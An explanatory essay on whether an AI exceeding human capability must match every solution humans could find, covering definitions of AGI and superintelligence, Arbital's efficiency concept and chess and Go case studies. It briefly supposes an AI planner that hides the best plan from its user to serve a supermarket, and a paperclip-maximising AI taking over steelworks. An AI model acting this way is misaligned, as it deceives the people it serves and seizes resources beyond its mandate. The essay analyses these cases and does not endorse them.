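# Does an AI only need to exceed human capability to match any solution humans could find?

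## The claim and the three ways it is used

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems routinely beat the strongest human players at chess and Go, and many forecasters expect AI to overtake people at intellectual work in general. Writers who discuss that prospect often also assume that once an AI exceeds human capability, its solution to any problem will be at least as good as the best one humans could find. They rely on this assumption when they argue about how dangerous such an AI could be, hope that it will cure diseases, or forecast when human researchers will have nothing left to contribute. They usually treat it as a step towards another conclusion, without arguing for it.

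At first, the claim hardly seems to need an argument. If a solver is better than every human, and a human then finds a better answer, the solver apparently wasn't better after all. For example, Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment theory, advises ordinary chess players to assume that a modern chess program will make no mistake they could understand as a mistake. If one of its moves looks odd to them, they have probably misjudged the position. It is easy to imagine the same relation between a very capable AI and all of humanity, on every subject.

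The habit of ranking AI systems by level also suggests that the claim is true. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a 2026 paper that criticises the ranking, describes it as a progression from narrow AI, which performs a fixed set of tasks, through artificial general intelligence (AGI) at roughly human level, to superintelligence, which exceeds humans in practically all domains. In such a ranking, a higher-level system can do everything that lower-level systems can do. The ranking assumes that systems can be ordered in this way. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers points out that talk of greater-than-human intelligence only makes sense if there is such a thing as intelligence and it can be compared between systems, which he grants for simplicity.

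The reasoning still has a gap. When people call one solver better than another, they usually mean that it scores higher overall on a set of problems, but the claim requires the AI to do at least as well on every problem. The best diagnostician in a hospital can still miss an illness that a junior colleague spots.

### Good's definition

The best-known early version of the idea comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician and former Bletchley Park codebreaker. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. His definition, which Chalmers reproduces, requires the machine to go far beyond "all the intellectual activities of any man", including the cleverest.

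The conclusion follows from the word "all" in the definition. Solving a problem is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine by definition surpasses any person at solving any problem. Good reasoned in the same way that, because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. He argued that this would lead to an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind, and that people would never need to invent anything again.

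This is logically sound, but a definition cannot show that any particular machine satisfies it. Even if an AI outplays every grandmaster and writes better code than any programmer, we cannot call it ultraintelligent without reason to believe that it also surpasses people at everything else, which is the point in dispute. The same is true of more recent definitions. Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines* describes AGI as a machine that can do any cognitive task at least as well as any human. Arbital's *Superintelligent* applies the term only to a system that, in every cognitive domain, either outperforms all humans by a significant margin or performs as well as anyone possibly could. The second condition covers games like tic-tac-toe, which a competent person already plays perfectly.

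Good compared the machine with "any man", meaning any individual, but many of the best human solutions are the work of laboratories or whole professions over decades. He also attached a condition that Chalmers's quotation leaves out. In the longer version printed in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, the machine is the last necessary invention only if it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good evidently did not think that ability alone would make the machine's solutions available to humans.

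### Two claims that are easy to confuse with it

Good also predicted that someone would more probably than not build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, as quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good*. Nobody did, but that doesn't refute the claim, which concerns only what would follow if an AI exceeded humans. Chalmers separates the two clearly by setting out the argument for superintelligence in numbered premises. One premise is that there will be an AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and it needs its own support. A reader could accept that premise and still doubt that such an AI would match every human solution, or reject the premise and still accept the conditional claim. Surveys about dates bear only on the prediction. In a 2023 poll of computer scientists, reported by the newsletter One Useful Thing, the average date for a machine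 that beats humans at every possible task was 2047, though later polling has moved that figure.

The claim is also much weaker than the idea that a sufficiently intelligent AI could do anything. *The Power of Intelligence* describes a common, often unspoken assumption that a superintelligence's power would be practically unbounded, and examines how physical law and other limits would constrain that power. Arbital also states that a superintelligence is not omnipotent, but adds that "bounded" does not mean "small", just as a supernova is extremely hot without being infinitely hot. The claim here requires only that the AI match the best that humans could do, so where humans could do nothing, the AI may do nothing too. At tic-tac-toe, for example, an AI that draws with any careful opponent would satisfy the claim, because humans can do no better.

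### Three uses

Some writers use the claim to set a minimum on what a very capable AI could do. They think of a workable plan and infer that the AI would have that plan or a better one. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* states this inference generally: if humans can neither foresee a systematic error in an AI's estimates nor think of a strategy that would serve its goal better, then it can "deploy at least any tactic a human can think of". The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls a scenario devised by humans his "lower-bound model" of what a sufficiently powerful AI could bring about in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*. His argument doesn't require him to believe that events would follow the scenario, only that the AI could achieve its goals at least as well as it would by following it.

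Others use the claim to justify handing unsolved problems to AI. Chalmers lists a cure for all known diseases and an end to poverty among the potential benefits of an intelligence explosion. Jan Leike and Joe Carlsmith have each written proposals for giving AI a large part of alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Such hopes often go beyond the claim, because an AI that only matches human solutions will not cure a disease that humans could never have cured. The claim implies only that the solutions will be no worse if people leave the search to the AI.

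Finally, forecasters use the claim to date the moment when human work stops adding anything. Vinding reports the common expectation that once machines do every cognitive task at least as well as people, human slowness will no longer hold back the design of better machines. But an AI can start winning every time years before it stops benefiting from human help. Arbital's *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal* puts computer chess at the "AI always wins" stage in 2006, and at the stage where human advice no longer improved the program's play only around 2016. The later date is rough, and the entry includes a request for a citation. In a comment on Arbital's entry about efficiency, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano doubted that being "smarter in every way" marks a fundamental threshold for safety or economic value, except with respect to how hard it is for humans to do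 anything useful.

### Finding a solution and judging one

A dinner illustrates the terms needed to examine the claim. Ana is cooking for eight friends on Saturday, and her problem is to decide what to serve and how. Every complete plan for the evening, good or bad, is a candidate solution. The standard of quality is whatever makes one plan better than another. Here, it is that everybody can eat the food and enjoys the evening. Her budget for the search and the meal is a hundred euros, an afternoon, and perhaps one trial run of the sauce.

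Any comparison between solvers has to account for their budgets. *Superhuman isn't well specified* gives the example of o3, a model that OpenAI announced in December 2024. On a set of 100 puzzles, o3 scored 87.5%, against about 64% for the average worker on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. o3 attempted each puzzle 1,024 times and chose the best option. The run used 5.7 billion tokens (the word fragments that such models read and write), about 5,700 times the length of *War and Peace*. A person could solve the puzzles for about $5 per puzzle. These figures describe one model at one time, since the cost of a given score tends to fall as models improve, but the claim that o3 beat the average worker is incomplete without them.

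In the same example, making 1,024 attempts finds candidate answers, and choosing among them is a separate task that requires judgment. Without that judgment, the extra attempts would have been of little use, because a correct answer earns no marks unless it is picked out from the wrong ones.

The relative difficulty of finding a solution and judging it varies with the problem. Finding a forgotten padlock combination may take all day, but checking it takes one tug on the shackle. Choosing a child's school is nearly the reverse. Parents can list the available schools in ten minutes and may still wonder twenty years later whether they chose well. In extreme cases, the judge lacks the knowledge to recognize a solution at all. Arbital gives the example of an eleventh-century reader looking at the blueprint for a modern air conditioner.

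### Four conditions

Four conditions would normally have to hold for an AI to match the best human solution to a given problem. They are the premises of the following argument.

1. Reach: the AI's search includes a solution at least as good as the best one humans would find.
2. Recognition: whoever selects among the candidate solutions can tell which is best.
3. Inputs: the AI has the information, tools, experiments and time that the human solution would draw on.
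4. Delivery: the AI works towards the standard by which its users judge solutions, and hands over the best it finds.
5. Therefore the solution that users receive is at least as good as the best one humans would find.

Suppose Ana asks an AI to plan her dinner this Saturday. Over hundreds of earlier evenings, its plans have turned out better on average than those of anyone she knows, but it can still fail her in four ways.

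Reach fails if the AI considers only sit-down meals. The best idea any of her friends would have had is a barbecue by the river, which suits this group on a warm evening far better than any sit-down meal, so spending more hours comparing menus would not help.

Recognition fails, for example, when the AI includes the barbecue as number 31 of 50 suggestions, but then ranks them by how appealing the descriptions sound and puts a lobster risotto first. Ana can make the same error if she chooses from the list herself.

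The AI may also lack information that a human has. One guest has recently developed a nut allergy and has told only Ana's brother. If the brother had planned the dinner, he would have left out the walnut cake. The AI cannot deduce the allergy from cookbooks, and it has no way to call the brother.

In a delivery failure, the AI finds the right plan and identifies it as right, but does not give it to Ana. A supermarket chain runs the service and has built it to favour menus that sell the most expensive ingredients, so she gets a worse plan.

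Reach, recognition and delivery are strictly enough for the conclusion. Inputs belong on the list because a solver who lacks a crucial fact will usually miss the good solution or fail to see that it is good, and because missing inputs need a different remedy. Ana's AI needed a telephone, and a cleverer planner without one would have served the same cake. An AI can sometimes match a human solution without what that solution drew on, since it only has to produce something as good. *When human level is the wrong threshold for AI* points out that an AI unable to replicate the human way of solving a problem may still solve it using abilities in which it exceeds people. For example, an AI that cannot taste a sauce might predict from thousands of recipes how it will turn out.

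The three uses depend on the conditions to different degrees. Someone setting a minimum on what a dangerous AI could do for its own purposes can ignore delivery, because the AI doesn't need to give its solution to anyone and judges the solution itself. A patient hoping for a cure from an AI needs all four conditions to hold, and also needs doctors and regulators who can tell a real cure from a plausible one. Someone forecasting when useful human work will end needs the conditions to hold on practically every problem in a field, because people can stay employed if there is even one kind of problem on which they still see something the AI misses.

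In each version of Ana's Saturday, the AI still planned dinners better on average than anyone she knew. The open question is whether exceeding human capability in a stronger sense, or by a wider margin, would guarantee all four conditions on every problem.

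## What it means to exceed human capability

Ana's AI exceeded human capability only in a modest sense. It did better on average than her acquaintances, but only at planning dinners, and the comparison did not account for each planner's time and money. "Exceeds human capability" has no definite meaning until somebody specifies the humans, the measure, the range of domains and the budget. "Superhuman" needs the same details, because it only means better than the humans in the comparison. Published definitions specify these details very differently.

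### Which humans

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), an AI scores 100% if it matches the range and level of skill of a well-educated adult. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, instead proposes giving the same tests to the AI and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. The AI's result for each of ten mental faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition, would be the share of the sample it outperforms.

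An AI at the 99th percentile in all ten faculties would match almost anyone in the sample. It could still be worse than the leading specialists in a field, because a random sample of adults is unlikely to include them. Burnell and colleagues accept that no practical sample captures the full range of human ability. They mention a stricter test, in which the AI must equal the sample's best score in every faculty, but note that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. One more participant can raise the maximum a lot but barely change the median. The claim that AI will match any human solution has the same difficulty, since the best solution humans could find is also a maximum.

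*Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) compares AI systems mainly with skilled adults. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary, a "competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" system the 90th and a "virtuoso" system the 99th. A "superhuman" system outperforms all humans.

An AI could outperform every individual human and still fall short of what humans can do together. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes individual from collective human capability in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In a passage quoted in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, he describes a machine that first roughly matches the human baseline and only later matches the combined intellectual capability of all humanity. He reserves the term "strong superintelligence" for a level far beyond that.

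### Which measure

A chess program's rating summarises many games against many opponents, so it can hide uneven results. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, imagines a version of Deep Blue, IBM's 1997 conqueror of the world champion, which could beat a champion but lose to an amateur. It would be hard to say whether such a program was good at chess. Test scores can also be a poor guide to ability. A score of 80% may mean only that the questions were easy, and two systems that both score 99% may differ greatly on harder questions. For a maze-solving program, Burden would rather know the largest maze it can reliably solve than the percentage it solves, because testers can raise the percentage by adding easy mazes.

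Most published definitions rely on such overall scores, so they compare AI with humans only on average. To match every human solution, an AI must do at least as well as humans on each problem.

*Political economy of superhuman AI* (Ismail, 2022) defines superhuman AI using two-player games, which is closer to the case-by-case kind of definition. An AI and a representative human play each game repeatedly and swap sides, and the one with the higher expected payoff outperforms the other. A superhuman AI must outperform the human in at least one game and must not be outperformed in any. Experts in each game must also not judge the AI's strategy to be below average.

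A single exception is enough to violate this definition, and Ismail proves that, under certain assumptions, one always exists. His example is the centipede game, in which two players take turns to stop or continue while the total payout grows. If both players reason perfectly, the player with the last move will stop, so the other player should stop just before that, and so on back to the first move. But in experiments with long versions of the game, people overwhelmingly continue at their first opportunity and earn much more than they would by stopping. An AI that stopped immediately would therefore do worse than the average person. If it continued often enough to avoid that, a human who had read its program could choose the most profitable reply and earn more than the AI.

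The proof assumes that the human can read the AI's program and always picks the best reply, while the AI cannot predict the human. Ismail concedes that a superhuman AI may be possible if any of these assumptions fails. The human in his proof wins by knowing the AI's plan, which is an advantage in information, not skill. The theorem is therefore weak evidence that humans will keep an advantage over AI. It does show how easily a solver that is excellent everywhere else can fail a definition that allows no exceptions.

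### How many domains

*Levels of AGI* also separates narrow systems from general ones. AlphaGo, which beat leading professionals at Go, counts as "virtuoso narrow AI". To reach a given level as a general system, an AI must perform at that level across most tasks, according to the summary in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025). The 2025 paper criticises the use of only two categories, narrow and general, and proposes five degrees of generality. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes these degrees as depending on how many tasks an agent masters and how varied they are.

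The word "most" makes these definitions much easier to satisfy. OpenAI has defined AGI as a system that "outperforms humans at most economically valuable work" (Goldman, 2024, *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*). A system could meet this definition and still be worse than people at a third of that work. Google DeepMind's 2025 wording, "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks", has a similar gap. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence is stricter, requiring that it "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". But "virtually all" still permits a few exceptions, and a single domain such as mathematics contains an enormous number of separate problems.

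### What budget

o3's 1,024 attempts at each puzzle have already shown how much a score can depend on what a system spends. Tools matter too. Burnell and colleagues want people and AI systems to have the same access to external tools during a test, but they would also evaluate an AI together with whatever tools are built into it. They admit that this is a little like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. They also want testers to record speed, since a system that fixes a coding bug in one minute is more useful than one that needs six hours.

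In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), the AI researcher Richard Ngo calls a system a t-AGI if, on most cognitive tasks, it beats most human experts who have time t for the task. A one-second AGI has to be good at things like recognising objects in images, while a one-month AGI has to beat experts at projects such as founding a company or making a scientific discovery. Ngo extends the idea to groups by defining a (t,n)-AGI as a system that outperforms n experts working together for time t. Superintelligence could then mean a system that outperforms eight billion people working together for a year.

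This definition makes the budget and the size of the group explicit, but it still covers only "most tasks", so a one-month AGI could lose to its human competitors on many month-long projects.

A 2024 experiment showed that the time allowed for a task can determine whether AI agents or human experts score higher. Wijk and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, built RE-Bench, a set of seven research-engineering tasks in machine learning. More than 60 human experts attempted tasks for eight hours each. When both sides had two hours per task, the best AI agents scored four times as high as the experts. At eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the best agent. The agents produced ideas quickly, but the experts gained more from extra time. Even so, an AI agent found the best solution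 to one task, writing a faster version of a low-level program for graphics chips than any expert did.

Those results describe the models of 2024. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues, also at METR, measured the length of software tasks by how long a skilled person takes to complete them. They reported that the length of task leading models could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Their study did not compare humans and AI given equal time, as RE-Bench did, but it suggests that the eight-hour crossover was soon out of date.

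AI performance in other professions also varies with the kind of task, as several tests collected in *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) show. On GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark covering 44 occupations, leading models tied with or beat experienced professionals on 48–71% of self-contained tasks. Commercial legal tools beat practising lawyers on overall research accuracy, by 80% to 71%, but trailed them by nine percentage points on tasks that required judgement about context. On tests by the company Mercor in banking, consulting, law and medicine, models scored 67% on tasks they could finish in one go and 24% on workflows with many steps. Most of these figures come from 2025, so they are a poor guide to current models' performance.

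### When a team beats an AI that beats each member

*Organizing Intelligence* is mainly a theoretical paper about how AI will change firms, and its opening example shows why the choice between individuals and teams matters. Workers have two skills, coding and writing. A coder has skills of (9,1), which means 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer has (1,9). To produce and document software, a firm needs both. Imas and colleagues therefore define competence as the harmonic mean of the two skills, an average that a low value pulls down sharply:

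competence = 2 / (1/coding + 1/writing)

For the coder this gives 2 / (1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8, and the writer gets the same result. If they form a team, the model averages their skills to (5,5), which gives a competence of 5. The team scores higher because each member makes up for the other's weakness, even though neither has improved at anything.

As an added illustration, suppose an AI has skills of (4,4). Its competence is 4, more than twice that of either person, so it beats every individual by this measure. It still loses to the pair, whose competence is 5. A second copy of the AI would not help, because two copies also average (4,4). The AI also codes worse than the coder and writes worse than the writer, even though it beats both overall.

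That ranking depends on the measure. With the ordinary average, the coder and the writer would each score 5 and beat the AI's 4 without forming a team. The harmonic mean suits a job that needs both skills, but an employer who needed only code would hire the coder.

Competence is not the only thing that determines what a team produces. The model also gives each worker a level of coordination, the ability to work well with others. Larger teams can divide the work more finely, but their members spend more effort keeping track of one another. In the example, output per worker is highest when

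team size = 1.75 / (1 − coordination) − 1

Coders and writers have a coordination level of 0.75, so their best team size is six. As coordination approaches 1, the best size grows without limit. Above 1, output per worker keeps rising however large the team becomes. Imas and colleagues use this threshold, together with the skill of the best humans, to distinguish four regimes of AI. The example has six coders, six writers and two coordinators, who are weak at both tasks but have a coordination level of 0.97. For an AI that is equally good at coding and writing, the regimes are:

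| Regime | Skill at each task | Coordination |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal AGI | From 1.69, the average human's competence, up to 9 | From 0.78, the human average, to just below 1 |
| Supercompetent AI | Above 9 | At most 1 |
| Supercooperative AI | At most 9 | Above 1 |
| Artificial superintelligence | Above 9 | Above 1 |

The (4,4) AI is a minimal AGI if its coordination lies in the range given in the first row. In another calculation, Imas and colleagues take an AI with the same task skills and raise only its coordination, leaving its coding and writing unchanged. They assume that a human worker costs at least as much as a copy of the AI. When the AI's coordination reaches about 0.85, teams of roughly eleven copies can produce the same output as human teams for less money, and the employment of coders and writers drops from twelve to zero. So the pair's 5-to-4 advantage applies to teams of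 equal size and equal coordination, and an AI can overcome it by working in larger teams.

In the general model, an AI is superintelligent if it "dominates the convex hull of human capabilities". The convex hull contains the average skills of every possible mix of humans, and the AI dominates it if it is better than every mix in every skill. The (4,4) AI fails because the mixed pair averages (5,5). An AI with (6,6) would beat that pair but still fail, because a team of only coders has a coding skill of 9.

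To exceed every human team in this model, an AI only needs to be better than the best human in each skill. A team's skill at coding, for example, is the average of its members' skills, so it cannot exceed that of the best coder. Real teams, however, can outperform their best member, since people with different approaches sometimes solve a problem that none of them would have solved alone.

Superintelligence also would not immediately make human workers useless in the example. Just after AI passes the threshold, coders and writers in a small market keep their jobs because they accept wages low enough to compete with the cost of running the AI. Their continued employment does not show that they find solutions the AI misses. The paper presents these scenarios as consequences of its assumptions, not as forecasts.

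### Can a single scale rank AI and humans?

The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that no single scale can rank minds without arbitrary choices. They define intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information. There are countless goals and environments, and a system may be very good with some and hopeless with others. To give a system one overall score, someone has to divide these into types and decide how much each type counts. Other equally reasonable choices can produce a very different score.

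Suppose an AI scores 90 in mathematics and 40 at interpreting everyday scenes, while a person scores 60 in both. If the two subjects count equally, the AI averages 65, which is higher than the person's 60. If scenes count twice as much as mathematics, the AI's average falls to about 57, which is lower than the person's. Neither weighting is obviously right.

The weights would matter less if all abilities rose and fell together. Psychologists have found that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and they summarise this pattern with a general factor called g. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that the debate about general intelligence in AI has largely ignored this research. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that the pattern holds for AI. They argue that, at best, success on IQ-test puzzles goes along with certain other abilities only in humans. A language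 model can score above the human average on such a test without having those other abilities.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel also predict that AI will remain "strange", with superhuman results in some areas and surprising failures in others. AI systems have a different architecture from brains and did not evolve to meet the same needs, so their strengths and weaknesses should differ. Image classifiers, for example, recognise objects under a huge range of conditions, yet can mislabel a picture after tiny changes that no person would notice. Chilson and Schwitzgebel therefore think that an AI with a mix of superhuman strengths and marked weaknesses is much more likely than one that outperforms people at virtually everything.

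Their argument against a single scale is convincing, but an AI can be broadly superior to humans without one. If the AI scored 90 in mathematics and 70 on everyday scenes, it would beat a person who scored 60 on both, however we weighted them. An AI therefore exceeds humans across a list of domains if it is ahead in each of them, and we don't have to decide which domain matters most. *Organizing Intelligence* uses this kind of comparison in its condition for superintelligence. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) uses a similar rule for its levels of AI. A system must pass a threshold in every family of abilities, so excellent reasoning cannot make up for poor memory. Its score in each family is its worst result on any of the test sets, with fixed resources.

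Comparing solvers domain by domain leaves many pairs unranked, because each is better in some domain. That is reasonable for the AI that scored 90 and 40. Whether AI will stay strange is a separate question from whether the idea of broad superiority makes sense. An AI's different architecture is a good reason to expect unfamiliar mistakes, but developers may be able to correct a weakness without making the system more like a human brain.

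The choice of domains still affects the result. An AI may be ahead of every mathematician in mathematics as a whole but behind some of them in geometry. If we list geometry separately, the AI may be ahead there too and still miss a proof that one geometer finds. Being at least level in every domain amounts to a case-by-case comparison only when each domain contains a single problem. If an AI makes a bizarre error on a problem that a person would have solved, it has failed to match a human solution, however intelligent it is. Chilson and Schwitzgebel rightly warn against treating one such error as proof that a system lacks general intelligence.

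## What it takes to match any solution humans could find

To match any solution humans could find, an AI has to do at least as well as humans could in every case. Doing better in many cases does not make up for doing worse in one. Two people who both accept this standard can still disagree about whether an AI has met it.

People may disagree about what "could" means. Matching solutions that humans have already published is often easy, since an AI may look them up. But nobody can list the solutions that humans have yet to find. How many they could find depends on how much time they have, because mathematicians may prove something in ten years that they couldn't prove in a week. It also depends on their tools. If people may consult the AI, they can copy its answer whenever they have nothing better, so the AI can at best match them.

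It also matters when we judge a solution. Suppose an AI advises a farmer to insure her crop against hail, her neighbour tells her to save the premium, and no hail falls. The neighbour's advice turned out better, even if the AI's advice was right given everything anyone knew in spring. If we judge by results, no AI can always match humans on problems like this, because among enough neighbours somebody will have guessed correctly. Comparing expected quality, the average over all possible outcomes weighted by probability, is fairer. But we have to decide whose information sets the probabilities. Ana's brother knew about the nut allergy, so given his information the walnut cake was a bad idea from the start. For a mathematical proof, expected and actual quality hardly differ, because anyone who understands the proof can see that it works.

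Finally, a solution is only better or worse according to somebody's preferences, so any comparison has to specify whose. The supermarket's dinner planner did badly by Ana's preferences but very well by the supermarket's.

### What a pair of scores can hide

Suppose an AI solves 90 of 100 problems and the best human solves 60. The AI does much better on average, but we can't tell from the two scores how many problems the human solves that the AI misses.

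If their successes are independent, the human is as likely to solve a problem that the AI misses as any other. The human then solves 60% of the AI's ten failures:

100 × 0.10 × 0.60 = 6

Suppose an AI solves 90 of 100 problems and a human solves 60. The human could have solved anywhere from zero to all ten of the problems the AI missed. If the number is zero, the AI matches the human on every problem. If the human did as well on those ten as on the full set, the number is six. It will be lower if people and AI find the same problems hard, and higher if they have opposite strengths. Finding the actual number requires comparing the results problem by problem.

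The gap can be much larger when the AI competes with many people at once. Suppose 1,000 people each have an independent 1% chance of solving a certain problem. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is

1 − 0.99^1000 ≈ 0.99996

An AI with a 50% chance of solving the problem is fifty times as likely to succeed as any one of these people. But somebody in the crowd will almost certainly solve it, so the AI falls well short of matching "any solution humans could find". Even 69 people would have a better chance than the AI, and they could all work separately, unlike the coder and the writer in the earlier example, who had to combine their skills.

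This result depends heavily on the attempts being independent. If all 1,000 people learned from the same textbook and try the same approach, they may all fail together, and their combined chance of success could be as low as 1%. The comparison also gives the crowd 1,000 attempts and the AI only one. With fifteen independent attempts, the AI would match the crowd. But repeated attempts by one system are often far from independent. If nothing in its search leads to the right approach, every attempt will fail for the same reason.

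### Efficiency

Arbital calls an AI "efficient" if it meets a version of the case-by-case standard. Efficiency is always relative to somebody, such as you or all of humanity, and applies to both the AI's estimates and its strategies.

An AI is epistemically efficient if you cannot tell in advance in which direction its estimates will be wrong. In Arbital's example, even a superintelligence may not get the number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun exactly right. But no human should be able to say that its estimate will probably be 10% too low because hydrogen atoms are light, since the AI could follow the same reasoning and correct the estimate itself.

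The closest familiar case is the stock market. Prices of heavily traded shares are often wrong, sometimes badly, but hardly anyone can reliably predict which way they will move. According to Arbital, knowing better than a superintelligence is at least as implausible as predicting a 20% rise in Microsoft's share price six months ahead without private information.

The stock market analogy works only for estimates, because a market does not choose between plans. Nobody can pay a stock market to design the best possible nuclear reactor. Companies do choose between plans, but often badly. For example, a company's share price may jump when it dismisses a chief executive whom investors had considered a bad choice for years.

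To be instrumentally efficient relative to you, an AI must choose a strategy that does at least as well, by the AI's own preferences, as the best one you can think of with the same options. Arbital predicts that a superintelligence will be efficient relative to every human and every human group, which would include the crowd of 1,000.

The definition settles some of the earlier ambiguities by using the AI's own preferences and allowing for bad luck, so the neighbour's good guess about the hail would not count against the AI. But if a member of the crowd finds a solution and can see that it works, that person knows of a better strategy than the AI's, and the AI is not efficient relative to the crowd.

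Forecasters can infer a good deal from efficiency. Imagine an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, and suppose somebody predicts that it will trade with humans for steel (X). If we can see that taking over the steelworks (Y) would produce more paperclips, we should expect the AI not to choose X. In symbols, the forecast of X is in trouble if, as far as we can see,

E[U | X] < E[U | Y]

where U measures how well an outcome serves the AI's goal and E is the expected value. This does not show that the AI will choose Y, because it may know of something better still. If it chooses X after all, Y probably had a flaw we missed, or X was better than it looked.

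To use this inference, a forecaster needs to know the AI's goal and options, and needs evidence that the AI is efficient. A high average score is not enough, because an AI that scores higher than humans on average may still have overlooked Y.

Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* uses chess to show how efficiency looks to an observer. Someone watching a 1985 chess program might have noticed that it tended to move its queen, even when this didn't help it win. An ordinary player without a computer's help couldn't detect such a habit in a 2015 program, though a grandmaster might have seen more.

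### From infrahuman to optimal

Arbital places efficiency on a ladder of ability within a single domain.

| Level | Meaning | Arbital's example |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly infrahuman | Can do nothing that its human operators cannot | Chess programs against a master, 1966 |
| Infrahuman | Clearly weaker than humans, but sometimes surprising | Chess programs against a master, 1986 |
| Par-human | Wins some contests and loses others | A home chess computer against a strong amateur, 1991 |
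| High-human | Performs like exceptionally able people | Chess just before 1996 |
| Superhuman | Always wins | Chess in 2006 |
| Efficient | Human advice no longer improves it | Chess around 2016 |
| Strongly superhuman | Far above humans, who may not understand how it wins | Go in 2017, showing the first signs |
| Optimal | Plays perfectly | Checkers in 2007 |

A system does not have to reach these levels in order. A tic-tac-toe program can be optimal without being superhuman. Arbital also notes that an AI can be strongly superhuman without being efficient. It may play far better than human masters, and astonish them, but still sometimes make moves they can see are wrong.

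An AI can be strongly superhuman without being efficient. "Strongly superhuman" describes the size of its overall lead, while "efficient" means there are no cases where humans could do better. A program that wins 99 games and loses the hundredth through a blunder any club player would avoid has an enormous lead but is not efficient. Some people argue that a true superintelligence would have to be efficient at everything. No chess or Go program is a superintelligence, but these programs show whether a very large lead in one domain has been enough to eliminate those cases there.

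### Chess positions that people solve and engines misjudge

Chess programs, or engines, have beaten the best humans for many years, but human players still enjoy finding positions that engines misjudge. In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) used collections of these positions to test AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess entirely by playing against itself.

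Many of the positions are fortresses, in which the weaker side has arranged its pieces so that the opponent can never break through, however many extra pieces it has, and the game is a draw. A person can see that the defense will hold and stop calculating. In a position composed by the physicist Roger Penrose, White draws by keeping the king on white squares. A version of AlphaZero with limited training at first rated this position as a win for White and then, after searching possible continuations, as a loss.

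With full training and 100 million simulated continuations per position, AlphaZero solved 30% of a "Challenge" set of 15 puzzles and 45% of a "Penrose" set of 53 fortresses and similar positions. Zahavy and colleagues write that humans can solve most puzzles of this kind, but they rely on earlier reports and did not test human players. Chess players also picked or composed the puzzles because the positions fool computers. The scores are therefore evidence that AlphaZero misses some things people see, but they do not show how often that happens in ordinary games.

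The program can learn to solve most of these positions. The version with limited training solved only 12% of the Challenge set and 4% of the Penrose set. The researchers then started half of its practice games from the puzzle positions, without showing it the solutions, and its scores rose to 76% and 96%. But what it learned generalised mainly to similar positions. It solved 88% of unfamiliar variations on positions it had practised, but only 12% when the researchers tested it on a Penrose position and variations that it had never practised. AlphaZero seems to have misjudged fortresses largely because they had rarely come up in its games against itself.

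Zahavy and colleagues also tried to compensate for AlphaZero's weaknesses by using a varied group of players. They trained ten AlphaZero players within one neural network and rewarded nine of them for using their pieces differently from the others. All ten searched each puzzle separately, and a simple rule chose one player using their own estimates. The table compares the results with those of Stockfish 15, a leading engine released in 2022, which had 20 minutes per move. "Hard Talkchess" is a set of 200 puzzles collected by computer chess enthusiasts.

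| Solver | Challenge | Penrose | Hard Talkchess |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 30% | 45% | 66% |
| Team, with a rule choosing the player | 42% | 50% | 78% |
| Team, if any player's solution counts | 53% | 55% | 84% |
| Stockfish 15 | 51% | 57% | 88% |

The team also played matches against the original AlphaZero from 74 opening positions. When the researchers chose a player for each opening by its results in other games, the team gained 50 Elo points, equivalent to scoring about 57%. The player with the best overall record was not the best in any single opening, so comparing averages and comparing case by case produced different results even among ten players that shared a network.

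Grandmasters used to beat engines by steering games towards positions the engines misjudged. Zahavy and colleagues describe a 2008 game in which Hikaru Nakamura blocked the position against Rybka, then the top engine, and offered it pieces until it overreached and lost. Such wins became rare as engines improved. Teams of humans and engines still outplayed engines alone until about 2016, as Arbital roughly dates it.

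Human advice can stop improving a chess engine's results while people can still see some of the engine's mistakes. Positions that people can solve but engines misjudge are rare in real games, and a human who keeps overruling a much stronger engine will usually be wrong. The ladder's example of efficiency in chess requires only that advice has stopped helping. Arbital's definition is stricter, and its entry on efficiency says chess programs had not reached the point where every apparent mistake must actually be a good move.

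### A Go program that beats professionals and loses to a weak opponent

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory, and they capture enemy stones by surrounding them completely. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned mainly by playing against itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs, which they call adversaries, solely to beat KataGo.

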